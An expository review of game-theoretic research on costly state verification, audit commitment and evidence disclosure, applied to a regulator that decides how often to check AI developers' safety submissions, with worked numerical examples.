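Unlike the IRS, an approval regulator can refuse a file without checking it. Suppose the reviewer in the constructed example has enough staff to check only 30% of clean files. If it approved the rest unchecked, withholding a bad result would be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so every developer with a bad result would withhold it, and the unchecked files would be too dangerous to approve. In equilibrium, the reviewer checks 30% of clean files, approves 50% unchecked and refuses 20% unchecked. Developers with bad results withhold them 40% of the time, and the reviewer's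 payoff falls to 0.108. The staff shortage also hurts developers with safe models, because a fifth of them are refused unchecked.

### Contracts with audits

The IRS takes tax rates and fines as given, but the principal in Khalil's *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts* (1991) also writes the contract. The principal hires an agent who knows whether its production costs are high or low. The contract sets an output and a payment for each case, and a low-cost agent can cheat by producing the output meant for a high-cost one. The principal can then pay for an audit, which always reveals the true cost. An agent caught cheating receives only its true cost and pays a penalty, which the principal keeps.

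Khalil notes that a principal who had promised to audit would want to shirk once every agent was truthful. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the principal was auditing as often as promised, and the principal could also save money by putting less effort into each audit. A long relationship or a reputation at stake might lead the principal to keep the promise, and he notes that a regulator would have both.

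Without commitment, the agent cheats and the principal audits at random, and the probabilities of both approach zero as the penalty becomes very large. The principal can also use the contract to make audits more worthwhile. In *Auditing Without Commitment*, Khalil (1997) finds that a high-cost agent has to produce more than it would if the principal knew its costs. The larger order increases the difference between the payment and a cheating agent's true cost, so the principal saves more by catching one. But an undetected cheat also gains more, and the principal audits more often than he would with commitment.

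A reviewer has no equivalent of this larger order if the law fixes the terms of approval. In the constructed example, nobody can adjust the stakes, so the checking rate needed to deter withholding is 0.4 whether or not the reviewer commits to a rate in advance.

Insurers have a similar problem with exaggerated claims. *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* models a policyholder who can misstate the size of a loss but cannot invent an accident. The insurer cannot commit to audits, so the policyholder sometimes lies. The best contract overcompensates large losses and, on average, undercompensates small ones.

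In all of these models, the facts already exist when the informed party makes its report. The taxpayer knows its income and the agent knows its costs, just as the developer knows its test results. Each can misrepresent or withhold these facts but cannot change how much evidence exists.

### When the sender designs the evidence

A developer may also choose which tests to run, and cheaper checking can affect that choice. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, study a sender who wants an audience to accept something, such as a product that may be good or bad. The order of moves is as follows:

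1. Before knowing whether the product is good, the sender commits to a public experiment. More informative experiments cost it more.
2. The receivers see the result.
3. Each receiver decides whether to pay for a check, which always reveals the truth. The cost differs between receivers and is private.
4. Each receiver accepts or rejects the product.

The sender cannot hide the result, so it can influence the receivers only through the design of the experiment. To reveal less, it has to run a less informative test, such as a lenient one that all good products and some bad ones pass.

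A check can hurt the sender if a receiver who was going to accept after good news discovers that the product is bad. It can also help the sender, because a receiver who was going to reject after bad news may discover that the product is good and accept it without any further effort from the sender.

In the simplest version, every receiver accepts if the probability that the product is good is at least 1/2. The sender pays κ times the variance of the beliefs that its experiment produces, so an experiment that leaves beliefs unchanged costs nothing. Lukyanov and Safaryan find that the effect of cheaper checking depends on κ:

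- If κ is below 2, the sender reveals at least as much as before. When it does reveal more, it makes good news more reliable, so that checks overturn fewer acceptances. The sender always loses from cheaper checking in this case.
- If κ is above 2, the sender reveals the same amount or less. When it reveals less, it makes bad news less conclusive. The experiment is then cheaper, and receivers who hear bad news are more likely to check and find that the product is good after all.

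Applying their formulas to one case shows who gains. Suppose the product is good with probability 0.3, κ is 2.5, and a receiver loses 1 by accepting a bad product or rejecting a good one. Receivers' checking costs are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum. The receivers' average loss in the table includes the cost of any checks they make.

| Highest checking cost | Probability of a good product after bad news | Share of receivers who check | Receivers' average loss | Sender's payoff |
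|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.714 | 0 | 42% | 0.195 | 0.240 |
| 0.519 | 0.25 | 58% | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| 0.500 | 0.30 (no experiment) | 60% | 0.210 | 0.180 |

In the first row, bad news is conclusive. In the last row, the sender runs no experiment, so the receivers have only their original estimate of 0.3. More of them check, but the additional checks do not make up for the information they lost from the experiment. Easier checking leaves both the receivers and the sender worse off in the last row than in the first. From the second row to the third, the sender gains and the receivers lose.

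These losses occur only because the sender changes the experiment when checking becomes cheaper. If the experiment stayed the same, cheaper checking would benefit the receivers. A government that subsidises checks, perhaps by paying for better testing tools, therefore cannot judge the policy by the number of checks.

The dividing line at κ = 2 depends on the assumption that all receivers need the same degree of confidence. When their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, checking gains the sender exactly as many acceptances as it loses. A sender that must spend any resources on information then provides none, however easy checking is. With a different spread of thresholds, easier checking can increase the information provided at low values of κ, reduce it at intermediate values and increase it again at high ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Public Persuasion with Endogenous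 Fact-Checking*, presented a "reverse comparative static" as its main result, but the later version shows that easier checking reduces disclosure only under certain conditions.

Receivers can also share what they find, as national institutes examining the same model might. Sharing tempts each to rely on the others. Suppose each of two receivers would check with probability 0.8 if it worked alone at a given level of public information. If they always shared their findings, each would check with probability 0.44, and the chance that a given receiver learned the truth would fall from 80% to 69%. Both would still be better off on average, because they would spend less on checks.

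### Other ways to time and target a check

The receivers in this model respond to the result itself, so their scrutiny is discretionary in the same sense as the reviewer's. *Bayesian Persuasion and Costly State Verification* (Pramanik, Roy and Venkatesh, 2026) considers an intermediate arrangement. The decision-maker sees how the sender's experiment works, then commits to a probability of checking before the result arrives. The sender can reduce that probability by providing more information, but doing so leaves the sender less able to steer the decision. A safety reviewer would do the equivalent by reading the developer's test plan and fixing the probability of a check before seeing any scores.

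In Yang's *Information Design with Costly State Verification* (2024), the receiver can pay to verify the truth, but the check may fail. According to Lukyanov and Safaryan, the sender in Yang's model never loses when checks become more expensive or less reliable. In their own model, the sender can sometimes gain from cheaper checks, because it pays for public information and receivers' discoveries can replace some of that spending.

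The finding that cheaper checks reduce withholding in the constructed example still holds. The developer there has already run its tests and can only hide a bad result, whereas the sender in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* chooses how informative the evidence will be. A cheaper check could therefore make a developer more honest about its existing results but less willing to pay for informative new tests. Real developers often decide both how much to learn and whether to disclose it, like the sender in the model by Dai and colleagues.

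*Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification* (Felgenhauer, 2017) models a sender who chooses experiments and can hide their outcomes, and a receiver who can spend resources to check how an experiment was designed. If the sender can design experiments without restriction, communication breaks down when every outcome is public, but persuasion is possible when the sender can hide adverse outcomes. A rule that forces developers to publish every result may therefore do little to make those results credible if the reviewer must still spend resources to find out how demanding the tests were.

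## What does a reviewer gain by fixing its scrutiny in advance, and who would believe it?

A larger penalty did not reduce withholding in the constructed example, because the reviewer responded by checking less. A reviewer that has committed to a level of scrutiny in advance cannot do that.

### The example with a binding rate

Suppose the reviewer binds itself to check 40% of clean files and approve the rest. At that rate, with F = 1, a developer with a bad result gains nothing by withholding it. If every such developer discloses, all the clean files come from safe models, and the reviewer's average payoff is:

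0.8 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.64

Its payoff with discretionary scrutiny was 0.379, so the value of commitment is about 0.26.

When the reviewer fixes its scrutiny in advance, the checking rate is the same as under discretion, but withholding falls from 21% to zero. Almost all of the reviewer's gain comes from no longer approving unsafe models, which had caused it a loss of 0.253. The loss from checks barely changes, falling from 0.168 to 0.160.

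| Policy for clean files | Checking rate | Bad results withheld | Reviewer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary, F = 1 | 40% | 21% | 0.379 |
| Discretionary, F = 3 | 20% | 21% | 0.379 |
| Committed, F = 1 | 40% | None | 0.64 |
| Committed, F = 3 | 20% | None | 0.72 |
| Committed to check every file | 100% | None | 0.40 |

Penalties help when the reviewer fixes its scrutiny in advance. Raising the penalty F to 3 halves the checking rate needed to deter withholding, and the reviewer benefits from checking less because no developer starts to withhold. Raising r, the value of a later release after repair, from 0.2 to 0.6 has the same effect.

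A reviewer can gain from committing to checks even where a discretionary reviewer would never check. If 97% of models were safe, a discretionary reviewer would approve every file unchecked and get 0.67, while a reviewer committed to the 40% rate would get 0.776. Above about 98%, unsafe models are so rare that the reviewer loses more than it gains by deterring their developers.

At exactly 40%, a developer with a bad result is indifferent between disclosing and withholding it, so a careful reviewer would check slightly more often. A reviewer that commits to 41% gets 0.636, but one that commits to 39% and approves the remaining files loses 0.615 on average, because every developer with a bad result withholds it.

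Jaag (2026), in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, builds such a margin into a formula. His regulator needs to know which of two groups of producers a public service should favour. It asks a representative of one group and commits to auditing the answer at random. If G is the gain from an undetected lie, L is what a liar loses when an audit exposes the lie, and m is the required margin, the lowest sufficient audit rate is:

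(G + m) / (G + L)

In the constructed example, a developer that withholds evidence gains 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if no check follows, but if caught it ends up 1.2 worse off than if it had disclosed. The formula gives a checking probability of 0.4 with no margin and 0.45 with a margin of 0.1. The extra checks reduce the reviewer's payoff by 0.02, but they mean developers still disclose if the reviewer has slightly underestimated their gain from withholding, for example because approval is worth 1.1 to them rather than 1.

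The required rate also rises with the value of approval. If a developer's most important model is worth 2 to it, the reviewer has to check 60% of such files. A single rate for all models would be too low for the ones developers most want to release or needlessly high for the others. Jaag finds that a regulator that relies on audits restricts the underlying activity more than one that can buy a reliable certificate for a fixed fee, because honest reports take more audits to secure as firms' gains from lying grow.

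### Costly state verification

Economists call this kind of problem costly state verification, because one party knows the facts and the other can learn them only by paying for a check. Jaag traces its study to a 1979 paper by Robert Townsend, and credits Border and Sobel (1987) with characterising random audits and Mookherjee and Png (1989) with studying audits alongside insurance and redistribution.

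In the last row of the table, checking every clean file also deters withholding, but it brings the reviewer only 0.40, hardly more than discretion. Most of the value of commitment in the example comes from being able to commit to a probability of checking. A random check deters withholding as well as a certain one if the expected loss from being caught is large enough.

The literature on arms control reached a similar result independently. In 1966, Michael Maschler showed what an inspector gains by announcing its strategy first, known as inspector leadership. Von Stengel extends the analysis to an inspected party that can violate more than once, with a reward that may differ each time, and finds the same pattern as in the constructed example. The inspector commits to the inspection odds it would have used anyway, and the inspected party, which would otherwise have violated some of the time,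 complies as long as inspections remain.

*Green antitrust conundrum* (Hashimzade, Hatsor and Jelnov, 2024) compares discretion with a cruder commitment, a promise to investigate every suspicious case. Some countries let competitors coordinate their prices if they need the money to adopt a cleaner technology. Firms can abuse this exemption by overstating the technology's cost. An inspector who sees a high price can pay to find out the true cost.

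Their answer depends on what the regulator believed beforehand:

- If the technology is very probably expensive, a discretionary inspector never investigates and firms with low costs always overcharge. The promise is worthwhile if investigations are cheap.
- If the technology is very probably cheap, a regulator with a discretionary inspector refuses the exemption altogether. The promise lets it grant the exemption safely, which is again worthwhile if investigations are cheap.
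- If the regulator is uncertain, a discretionary inspector investigates at random and firms sometimes overcharge. The promise is then worthwhile if investigations are expensive.

The last result holds because a discretionary inspector tolerates more abuse when investigations cost more, so the promise prevents more abuse, even though it means paying for more investigations. In the constructed example, the advantage of committing to check every clean file over discretion likewise grows with the cost of a check, from 0.005 at a cost of 0.25 to 0.021 at 0.5 and 0.056 at 0.8.

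A reviewer can commit in advance to how it will decide, as well as to how many checks it will run. In Erlanson and Kleiner's model, the decision-maker commits to some decisions it would not otherwise make, because doing so reduces the need for verification. A reviewer could do this by sometimes approving a model whose developer admits a bad result, which gives developers more reason to be honest and so reduces the need for checks. In the constructed example, the reviewer would lose 0.02 by approving 1% of such models and gain only 0.0016 from running fewer checks. The approach could make more sense where the admitted problem is minor.

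### Lighter checks for some submissions

The committed reviewer in the example already bases its scrutiny on what is disclosed, because it checks only clean files. If it checked 40% of all files, including those that admit a bad result, its payoff would fall from 0.64 to 0.60, and the extra checks would deter nobody.

Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026), in *When to Request Evidence?*, find a related policy when evidence goes out of date. Their main case is the American system for allocating livers from deceased donors, which gives priority to sicker patients. Transplant centres must update the scores of the most critical patients every seven days and those of other patients as rarely as once a year, but may update them sooner. An earlier study of the records found that centres promptly reported changes that raised a patient's priority and delayed reporting changes that lowered it.

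In their model, a decision-maker plans what evidence to request from an agent over two periods. If it ignores the agent's incentives, its requests do not depend on earlier results. But the agent can then take a test that nobody requested and show the result only if it helps. The best policy the decision-maker can commit to in advance often prevents this by asking for new evidence after a favourable report. A safety reviewer following the same logic would schedule repeat tests for the models with the best early results, even though it might feel most comfortable leaving those models alone.

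Another common idea is to offer a lower chance of a check in return for a fuller submission. Suppose a developer can submit either a short clean file, with a 40% chance of a check, or a fuller one with raw transcripts and test schedules, with a 20% chance. Checks delay a release a little, and developers with safe models can assemble the fuller file with almost no effort, so they prefer it. A developer hiding a bad result has to remove every trace of it from the additional material, which reduces its payoff by 0.4. At a checking rate of 20%, the payoff from withholding is then 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2, the same as from disclosing. The reviewer gets 0.72, as it would with the larger penalty.

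This policy works only while a fuller file is harder to produce for a developer with something to hide. If better software reduces the effort of removing the traces from 0.4 to 0.1, withholding a bad result is worth 0.5 to the developer at the lighter checking rate. Every developer with a bad result then submits a full, tidy and misleading file, and the reviewer loses 0.9 on average until it changes its policy. To restore deterrence, the reviewer has to raise its checking rate to 35%, which leaves it a payoff of 0.66. Longer files also take longer to check. Even if removing the traces still takes 0.4, the reviewer's payoff returns to 0.64 if a fuller file takes twice as much effort to check, and it gains nothing from the policy.

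Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, studies both difficulties in scientific peer review. Researchers know the quality of their own work, but a journal editor sees only its scope, meaning how ambitious and elaborate it is. Before any paper arrives, the editor commits to a menu that assigns a depth of review to each level of scope. Elaborate work appeals less to weaker researchers, so requiring greater scope helps keep them from choosing the option meant for stronger ones.

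An editor who could observe quality would divide reviewers' time so that an extra hour established the same amount of knowledge on any paper. When quality is hidden, the editor has to depart from this rule. Authors in the model want deep review because it certifies their work, so deep review of strong papers would tempt weak researchers to pass their own papers off as strong. The editor therefore reviews strong papers less than the rule would require and weak papers more, so that weak researchers choose the review meant for them.

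In a safety review the incentive is reversed, since developers want less scrutiny. But in both settings the reviewer misallocates its time. In the constructed example, the committed reviewer checks 320 of 1,000 models, all of them safe. It learns nothing from these checks and makes them only because they affect what other developers do.

Generative AI undermines the editor's menu by making elaborate papers easy to write. The editor has to demand more scope to keep weak researchers out, and reviewers have to read all of it. Achim proves that as papers get easier to write, preserving a given difference in treatment eventually takes more time than reviewers have, if their total time is fixed. The editor then has to narrow the differences or treat everyone alike. Reviewers, who volunteer according to how much their time contributes, may also withdraw. Past some level of technology, the amount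 of verified knowledge stops rising and may fall, even though the editor always chooses the best available policy. Easier writing would never have this effect if the editor could observe quality.

These results are theoretical, but there is some evidence for their premise. Achim cites a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, which estimated that researchers who adopted language models produced between 24% and 89% more manuscripts. Polish also stopped being a sign of quality in manuscripts written with such help, where more sophisticated prose went with a lower chance of publication, the reverse of the pattern for other manuscripts.

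One of Achim's remedies is a submission fee that rises with scope, which strong researchers are more willing to pay. Journals that charge a fee usually charge a flat one, which affects who submits but not which treatment they choose. A safety reviewer could not simply adapt the scope-based fee by selling lighter checks. Halving the checking rate spares an honest developer some delay, but it is worth 0.4 to a developer hiding a bad result, so the fee would drive away honest developers first. The reviewer would have to charge for lighter treatment in a way that costs a dishonest developer more, such as a deposit that the developer forfeits if a hidden result comes to light.

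### The temptation to stop

Once every developer discloses its evidence, the reviewer finds nothing when it checks and is tempted to stop checking. Stopping would raise its payoff from 0.64 to 0.80 if developers didn't notice, but if they expect it to stop, they withhold evidence as before.

A promise to check may deter withholding even if developers only partly believe it. Suppose they assign probability b to the reviewer being bound by its promise, and assume that otherwise it will never check. They then respond to the expected checking rate, which is b times the announced rate. With b = 0.8, the reviewer has to announce a rate of 50% to deter withholding, and its payoff is 0.60 if the promise is genuine. If b is below 0.4, even a promise to check every clean file will not deter withholding.

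A legal duty to check is the most direct way to make the promise credible. The law could fix the rate and set aside money that the reviewer can spend only on checks. Setting the money aside helps even if nobody enforces the rate, because the reviewer no longer gains much by skipping a check. If its perceived cost of a check fell from 0.5 to 0.05, a fully discretionary reviewer would keep checking until only 2% of bad results were withheld, compared with 21% before. But a check also takes up scarce experts' time and may lead to a quarrel with the developer, and no budget rule removes those reasons for skipping it.

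The budget also has to allow for chance. With 20 clean files a year and a 40% chance of checking each, the reviewer will average eight checks a year, but a budget for eight would be too small in four years out of ten. A budget for twelve would be too small about once in fifty years.

Von Stengel's model shows why it matters that an inspector can run out of inspections. Suppose an inspector has one inspection for four releases, the developer can see whether it has been used, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain from an undetected one. His formula gives a one in five chance of inspecting the first release. If the inspection is still available, the chance rises to one in four for the second release and one in three for the third, and the fourth is certain to be inspected. A developer facing an inspector bound to these odds complies until the inspection takes place, and can then violate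 the rules without risk of being inspected. A reviewer can avoid this problem by deciding at random, independently for each file, whether to check it, and by funding however many checks result.

The legislature may also lose patience. After several years in which hundreds of checks found no concealment, the checking budget would be easy to cut, even though a successful policy produces that same result.

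### Lotteries and outside inspectors

Unless a public lottery selects the files, outsiders find it hard to tell whether the reviewer is keeping to its odds. Suppose a reviewer that promised to check 40% of clean files has checked five of the year's 20. An honest reviewer would check five or fewer in one year out of eight by chance, while a reviewer that had secretly halved its rate would check five or more in over a third of years. If everyone can see the draw, a single selected file left unchecked shows that the reviewer broke its promise.

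A lottery determines which files the reviewer checks, but not how well it checks them. Suppose overworked staff hurry, and a check finds a withheld result only half the time. The reviewer checks 40% of clean files, but a developer who withholds a result has only a 20% chance of being caught. Withholding is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so every developer with a bad result withholds it. The reviewer would have to make twice as many checks of this quality to restore deterrence. A lottery also makes no use of warning signs that an experienced reader might notice in a particular file.

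Someone else could check the reviewer. In *Audit the Auditors* (2026), a stakeholder verifies clean audit reports and, in one version, fixes the resources for this before the auditor starts work. But this second body would face the same temptation to stop checking once the first is doing its job.

The reviewer could also hand the decision to an inspector who wants to check. In 1989, Melumad and Mookherjee proposed delegation as a form of commitment for income-tax audits. A government that would be tempted to save money on audits can appoint someone who doesn't have that temptation.

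The difficulty lies in choosing the inspector's incentives. Suppose the inspector considers approving an unsafe model ten times as bad as the reviewer does, a loss of 100 instead of 10. The inspector is then willing to check even when only one clean file in 200 omits a bad result, so developers withhold just 2% of their bad results. By the reviewer's own standards, the payoff is 0.615, close to the 0.64 from a binding rate. The inspector's appointment deters withholding without a binding promise about any particular check, so the appointment has to be public and hard to reverse.

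Rewarding inspectors for finding concealment also reduces it, as when a tax agency keeps the fines it collects, but an inspector paid for discoveries has little reason to investigate when it expects to find nothing. In the model by Hashimzade and colleagues, the inspector keeps the fines, and each fine is larger than the cost of an investigation, but the inspector still never investigates if it thinks the chance that violations are possible is low enough.

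Paying the inspector for each completed check solves that problem, because the inspector will then carry out as many checks as the contract allows, whatever they find. But the inspector earns the same for a careless check as for a thorough one. Achim raises this objection to paying reviewers by the hour or by the report. Careless checks weaken deterrence as much as missing ones do, and they are harder for outsiders to see.

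### Reputation and the meaning of silence

A reviewer that handles many submissions may keep its promise to protect its reputation. Suppose everyone can see the draws and the checks. Skipping one check saves the reviewer 0.5 today. If developers then never believe it again, it loses about 0.26 on each later submission, so after two of them it has lost more than it saved. Keeping the promise is therefore worthwhile if the reviewer values the next submission at least about two-thirds as much as the present one.

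That condition may be harder to meet than it looks, because it assumes a steady flow of submissions, officials who stay long enough to suffer the consequences, and developers who can observe what happens. If major releases are rare, or the agency's head is about to leave, the saving may look more attractive.

A reviewer's reputation can also suffer when it has done nothing wrong. In the earlier example, developers are 80% sure that the reviewer is bound to check half of all clean files. If there is no public draw and they see one clean file go unchecked, their confidence falls to two-thirds, because this would happen half the time with a bound reviewer and always with an unbound one. The expected checking rate is then 33%, which is too low to deter withholding.

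*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) analyses this kind of learning over many periods. In each period, a firm decides whether to violate a rule without knowing whether its inspector is functioning or constrained. A constrained inspector audits at a fixed low rate. A functioning one chooses between two levels of effort, both of which produce more frequent audits, though some planned audits fail to happen even at full effort. An audit may miss a violation, but a detected violation ends the relationship.

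Each missed audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector is constrained. After enough missed audits in a row, under certain conditions on payoffs and beliefs, a firm that responds to incentives violates the rule even though a functioning inspector is trying its hardest. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. The firm has become more pessimistic about the inspector's capacity, although that capacity has not changed, and greater effort by the inspector does not help unless an audit takes place.

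One of the paper's numerical examples shows how fast a firm's beliefs can change. A constrained inspector audits 2% of the time, a functioning one making a full effort audits 80% of the time, and the firm initially thinks the two types are equally likely. If the firm assumes that a functioning inspector is making a full effort, it puts the probability of an audit at 41%. After one missed audit, that falls to 15%. A firm that cared only about the current period would need the probability to be at least 22% to comply.

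Firms that care about the future are harder to tempt, since being caught ends the relationship. For them, Lukyanov proves only that the trap must occur after a very long run of missed audits. In the same example, 61 missed audits are enough if the players value the next period half as much as the current one, and 575 are enough if they value it 90% as much. These figures are upper bounds from the proof, not forecasts, and the paper does not claim that the trap is likely. It also assumes that a functioning inspector, even a lazy one, audits more often than a constrained one. Without that assumption, a missed audit need not be a bad sign.

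A clean audit, one that finds nothing, restores much of the firm's respect for the inspector. In the example, one clean audit at the start would raise the expected audit rate to about 78% if a functioning inspector kept making a full effort. But it also makes the inspector more confident that the firm is honest, so the inspector has less reason to make that effort.

Lukyanov also compares inspection systems with the same average audit rate. In a system with a higher minimum rate and a lower maximum, the firm's expected audit rate stays higher during a stretch without audits, because the absence of an audit is weaker evidence about which kind of inspector the firm faces. Under further conditions, such a system also reduces expected harm, although in the paper's example the expected loss over two periods falls only from 12.96 to 12.94. A reviewer with uneven staffing might therefore do better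 to guarantee a modest number of checks every month than to alternate between intense campaigns and long gaps.

To be believed, the reviewer has to publish the checks that found nothing. Firms in this model learn from clean audits only because they can see them, so a regulator that publishes only its enforcement actions hides the evidence that would keep developers honest. Under the 40% policy in the constructed example, every check comes back clean, so a public list of concealed results would be empty whether the reviewer checked hundreds of files or none.

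## When is commitment unnecessary, or worse than judgement?

A promise to check is hard to make credible, so a reviewer should know when it can do without one. In Milgrom's persuasion game, a reviewer with full discretion learns everything, so it needs no such promise. Discretion can be as good as the best binding policy even when developers succeed in hiding bad results. In other cases, a binding policy is worse than informed judgement.

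### When hard evidence is enough

According to *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004, 2006) and later Sher (2011) studied a sender who holds verifiable evidence and chooses what to disclose, and identified conditions under which the receiver cannot gain by committing to a response. In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) prove a similar result for a model in which an agent chooses which evidence to show and a principal chooses a reward. Under their conditions, the principal does equally well whether it fixes the rewards in advance or sets them after seeing the evidence.

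Hart and colleagues illustrate this with a professor who negotiates a salary with a dean. The dean wants to pay what the professor is worth, and the dean's loss is the square of the error. Half of professors have no evidence about their work and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad news, such as a rejected paper, and are worth 30.

Without a binding policy, professors with good news show it and earn 90. Those with bad news keep quiet. The dean pays every silent professor 50, the average value of the silent group, and the average squared error is 150.

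To get professors to reveal bad news, the dean would have to pay at least as much for it as for silence. But professors with bad news are worth less than professors with no evidence, so any such policy moves some salary away from what the professor is worth. If the dean promised 60 for silence and 30 for bad news, professors with bad news would stay silent and the average squared error would rise to 225. If the dean promised 30 in both cases, professors with bad news would have no reason to hide it, but those without evidence would earn half their value and the error would rise to 450.

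The version of Dye's model with uniform scores shows why commitment adds nothing. Suppose the reviewer wants the breadth of a release to match the model's score, and loses the square of any difference. It binds itself to treat every silent developer as if its score were x. A share e of developers have evidence, and they hide scores below x. The reviewer's average loss is:

(1 − e)[1/12 + (1/2 − x)²] + e·x³/3

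The first term comes from developers without evidence and the second from developers hiding a result. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best binding policy:

e·x² + 2(1 − e)x − (1 − e) = 0

This equation also determined the estimate made by a reviewer with full discretion. With e = 0.75, both reviewers treat silence as a score of 1/3, and the average loss is 0.037. A reviewer bound to a harsher policy of x = 0.2 would have an average loss of 0.045, and one that treated silence as a score of 0 would have an average loss of 0.083.

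The two answers agree because the reviewer gains almost nothing when developers at the cutoff disclose. If it lowers x slightly, a few more developers disclose, but their scores are almost exactly x, and the reviewer was already treating them as if they scored x. The reviewer's only remaining aim is to be as accurate as possible about the developers who stay silent, which a reviewer with discretion does anyway.

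The value of commitment can be zero even when the outcome is poor. In this example, a quarter of all developers still hide a bad result. The theorem implies only that the reviewer cannot improve the outcome by announcing its responses in advance, so it would have to change something else, such as how often developers have evidence.

American law forbids a judge or jury to infer anything adverse from a defendant's refusal to provide information. Hart and colleagues conclude that, in their model, such a rule can only make decisions less accurate, because the best binding policy makes the same inferences as a rational observer would. Criminal courts have other reasons for the rule, but a safety regulator has fewer. A statute that barred the regulator from counting missing results against a developer would resemble the promise to pay silent professors 60.

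### What the theorem assumes

The result of Hart and colleagues depends on the following conditions:

- The agent's evidence is hard, and it can always show everything it has. If it can leave out one result and then another, it can leave out both at once.
- Every agent wants as high a reward as possible, whatever its evidence.
- Showing evidence affects the agent's payoff only through the reward that the principal chooses.
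- The reward can take any value on a scale. For any belief the principal might hold, one reward is best, and its expected payoff falls as the reward moves away from that level in either direction.
- The players are in a truth-leaning equilibrium. An agent that does equally well by telling the whole truth tells it, and the principal takes any unexpected disclosure at face value.

Hart and colleagues show what happens without the second condition. Suppose half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and the other half have bad news and are worth 30. The professors with bad news want a salary as close as possible to 50, because a higher one would bring duties they dislike. Suppose also that the dean has full discretion. If every professor with bad news disclosed it, the dean would pay them 30 and pay the silent professors 60. Since 60 is closer to 50 than 30 is, professors with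 bad news hide it. The dean therefore pays everyone 45, with an average squared error of 225.

A dean who could commit would do much better by paying 65 for silence and 35 for bad news. Professors with bad news then have no reason to hide it, and the average squared error falls to 25. The dean has to overpay both groups by 5, and without the commitment would cut both salaries after seeing the evidence. The nearest case in product safety might be a developer that knows its product has a defect and wants a limited release, but fears the liability of a full one.

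Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms With Evidence*, extend the analysis to several agents who each hold evidence, as when several laboratories report to one regulator. In the class of problems they study, commitment is unnecessary and the principal gains nothing by choosing at random. They construct a simple disclosure game between the principal and each agent, then build the equilibrium of the larger game from the agents' strategies in these smaller games. They assume simple type dependence, which means that each agent has either the same payoff function over the principal's actions or its exact negative. Agents may therefore disagree about which of two actions is better, but not about the size of the payoff difference between them.

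Random choice was valuable in the constructed example because it saved on costly checks, whereas the evidence in these theorems needs no checking. *Mechanisms With Evidence* also uses an equilibrium of a related evidence game to characterise certain costly-verification models, in which the principal pays for checks. This makes those models easier to solve, but it does not show that a reviewer who has to pay for checks will carry them out without being bound to.

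### Which equilibrium?

A disclosure game can have several equilibria, and the theorems compare the best binding policy with a particular one. A 2017 draft of *Mechanisms With Evidence* states that there is an equilibrium in which the principal does as well as it could with commitment, but the players might end up in a different one.

Hart and colleagues give an example with four kinds of professor. 50% have no evidence and are worth 60, 25% have only bad news and are worth 30, 20% have only good news and are worth 102, and 5% have both and are worth 42. In the equilibrium that the theorem selects, professors with good news show it, leave out any bad news they have, and earn 90, while everyone else earns 50.

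But in another equilibrium, nobody shows anything and everyone earns 60. Professors with good news keep it to themselves because the dean would suspect that anyone who shows it is also hiding bad news. The dean's average squared error is 594, compared with 294 in the better equilibrium. A binding promise to pay 90 for good news would halve that error, so commitment is valuable to a dean in this equilibrium. Truth-leaning removes the equilibrium by requiring the dean to take unexpected good news at face value, so a professor who showed it would earn 102 instead of 60.

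Assuming away the bad equilibria is not always justified. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) describes an incumbent who knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for the voter, and can reveal this or say nothing. The two cases are equally likely. The voter gets 1 from electing the better challenger, 0 from electing the worse one and 0.9 from re-electing the incumbent, who wants only to stay in office. In one equilibrium, the incumbent always stays silent and wins.

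In the voter's best equilibrium, the voter treats silence as strong evidence for one particular challenger and elects that challenger. The incumbent then loses whether he speaks or not, so he may as well reveal the truth, and the voter gets 1. This equilibrium is strange because the incumbent would like to stay silent in both cases, so silence gives the voter no reason to favour either challenger. If the silent equilibrium is the realistic one, a voter who could commit to voting out any silent incumbent would gain 0.1.

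Gieczewski and Titova reject an equilibrium if some group of types could gain by jointly announcing a different disclosure. The group must consist of exactly the types that can and want to join, and all of them must gain once the receiver understands who has joined. The incumbent's revealing equilibrium fails this test. Every truth-leaning equilibrium of an evidence game passes it, so there is a reason to expect the reviewer's best outcome in those games besides its convenience for the reviewer. The test is easier to pass in an evidence game because a group that pools its evidence gets a reward between those its members would earn separately. Pooling therefore cannot benefit every member, as it can for the incumbent, who wins office only by keeping the voter uncertain.

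### Approve or refuse

Many reviewers cannot choose a reward on a scale. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) shows that a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist when the receiver has only a few possible actions. In its example, a manufacturer seeks FAA approval for an aircraft design. Half of all designs are bad, and the manufacturer of a bad design has evidence of the fault with probability 2/3. The FAA gains 1 by approving a good design and loses 2 by approving a bad one, so it approves only if the probability that the design is good is at least 2/3.

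If manufacturers disclosed every fault they knew of, three in four files reporting no faults would come from good designs, and the FAA would approve them. Manufacturers would then hide their faults. In equilibrium they hide at least a quarter of the faults they know of, and the FAA refuses every design. But a manufacturer that expects refusal whatever it reports loses nothing by disclosing its faults, and truth-leaning requires it to disclose them in that case. The FAA would then approve files reporting no faults again, so no equilibrium satisfies truth-leaning.

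Commitment still has no value in this example. Manufacturers have nothing to gain by disclosing faults unless the FAA promises to approve designs with admitted faults at least as often as those without. It would then approve good and bad designs equally often, at an average loss of 0.5 per approval. The FAA does best by refusing every design, with or without a binding policy, even though half of the designs are good.

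The outcome depends on small details of the manufacturer's incentives. Jiang finds that if telling the truth carries a tiny reward, manufacturers hide exactly a quarter of the known faults and the FAA approves clean files with a tiny probability. If instead the manufacturer is slightly unsure of the FAA's standards, it hides every fault, because a clean file then has some chance of approval. The constructed example without checks is like the first case with a larger reward. A developer that discloses gets 0.2, and the reviewer approves one clean file in five.

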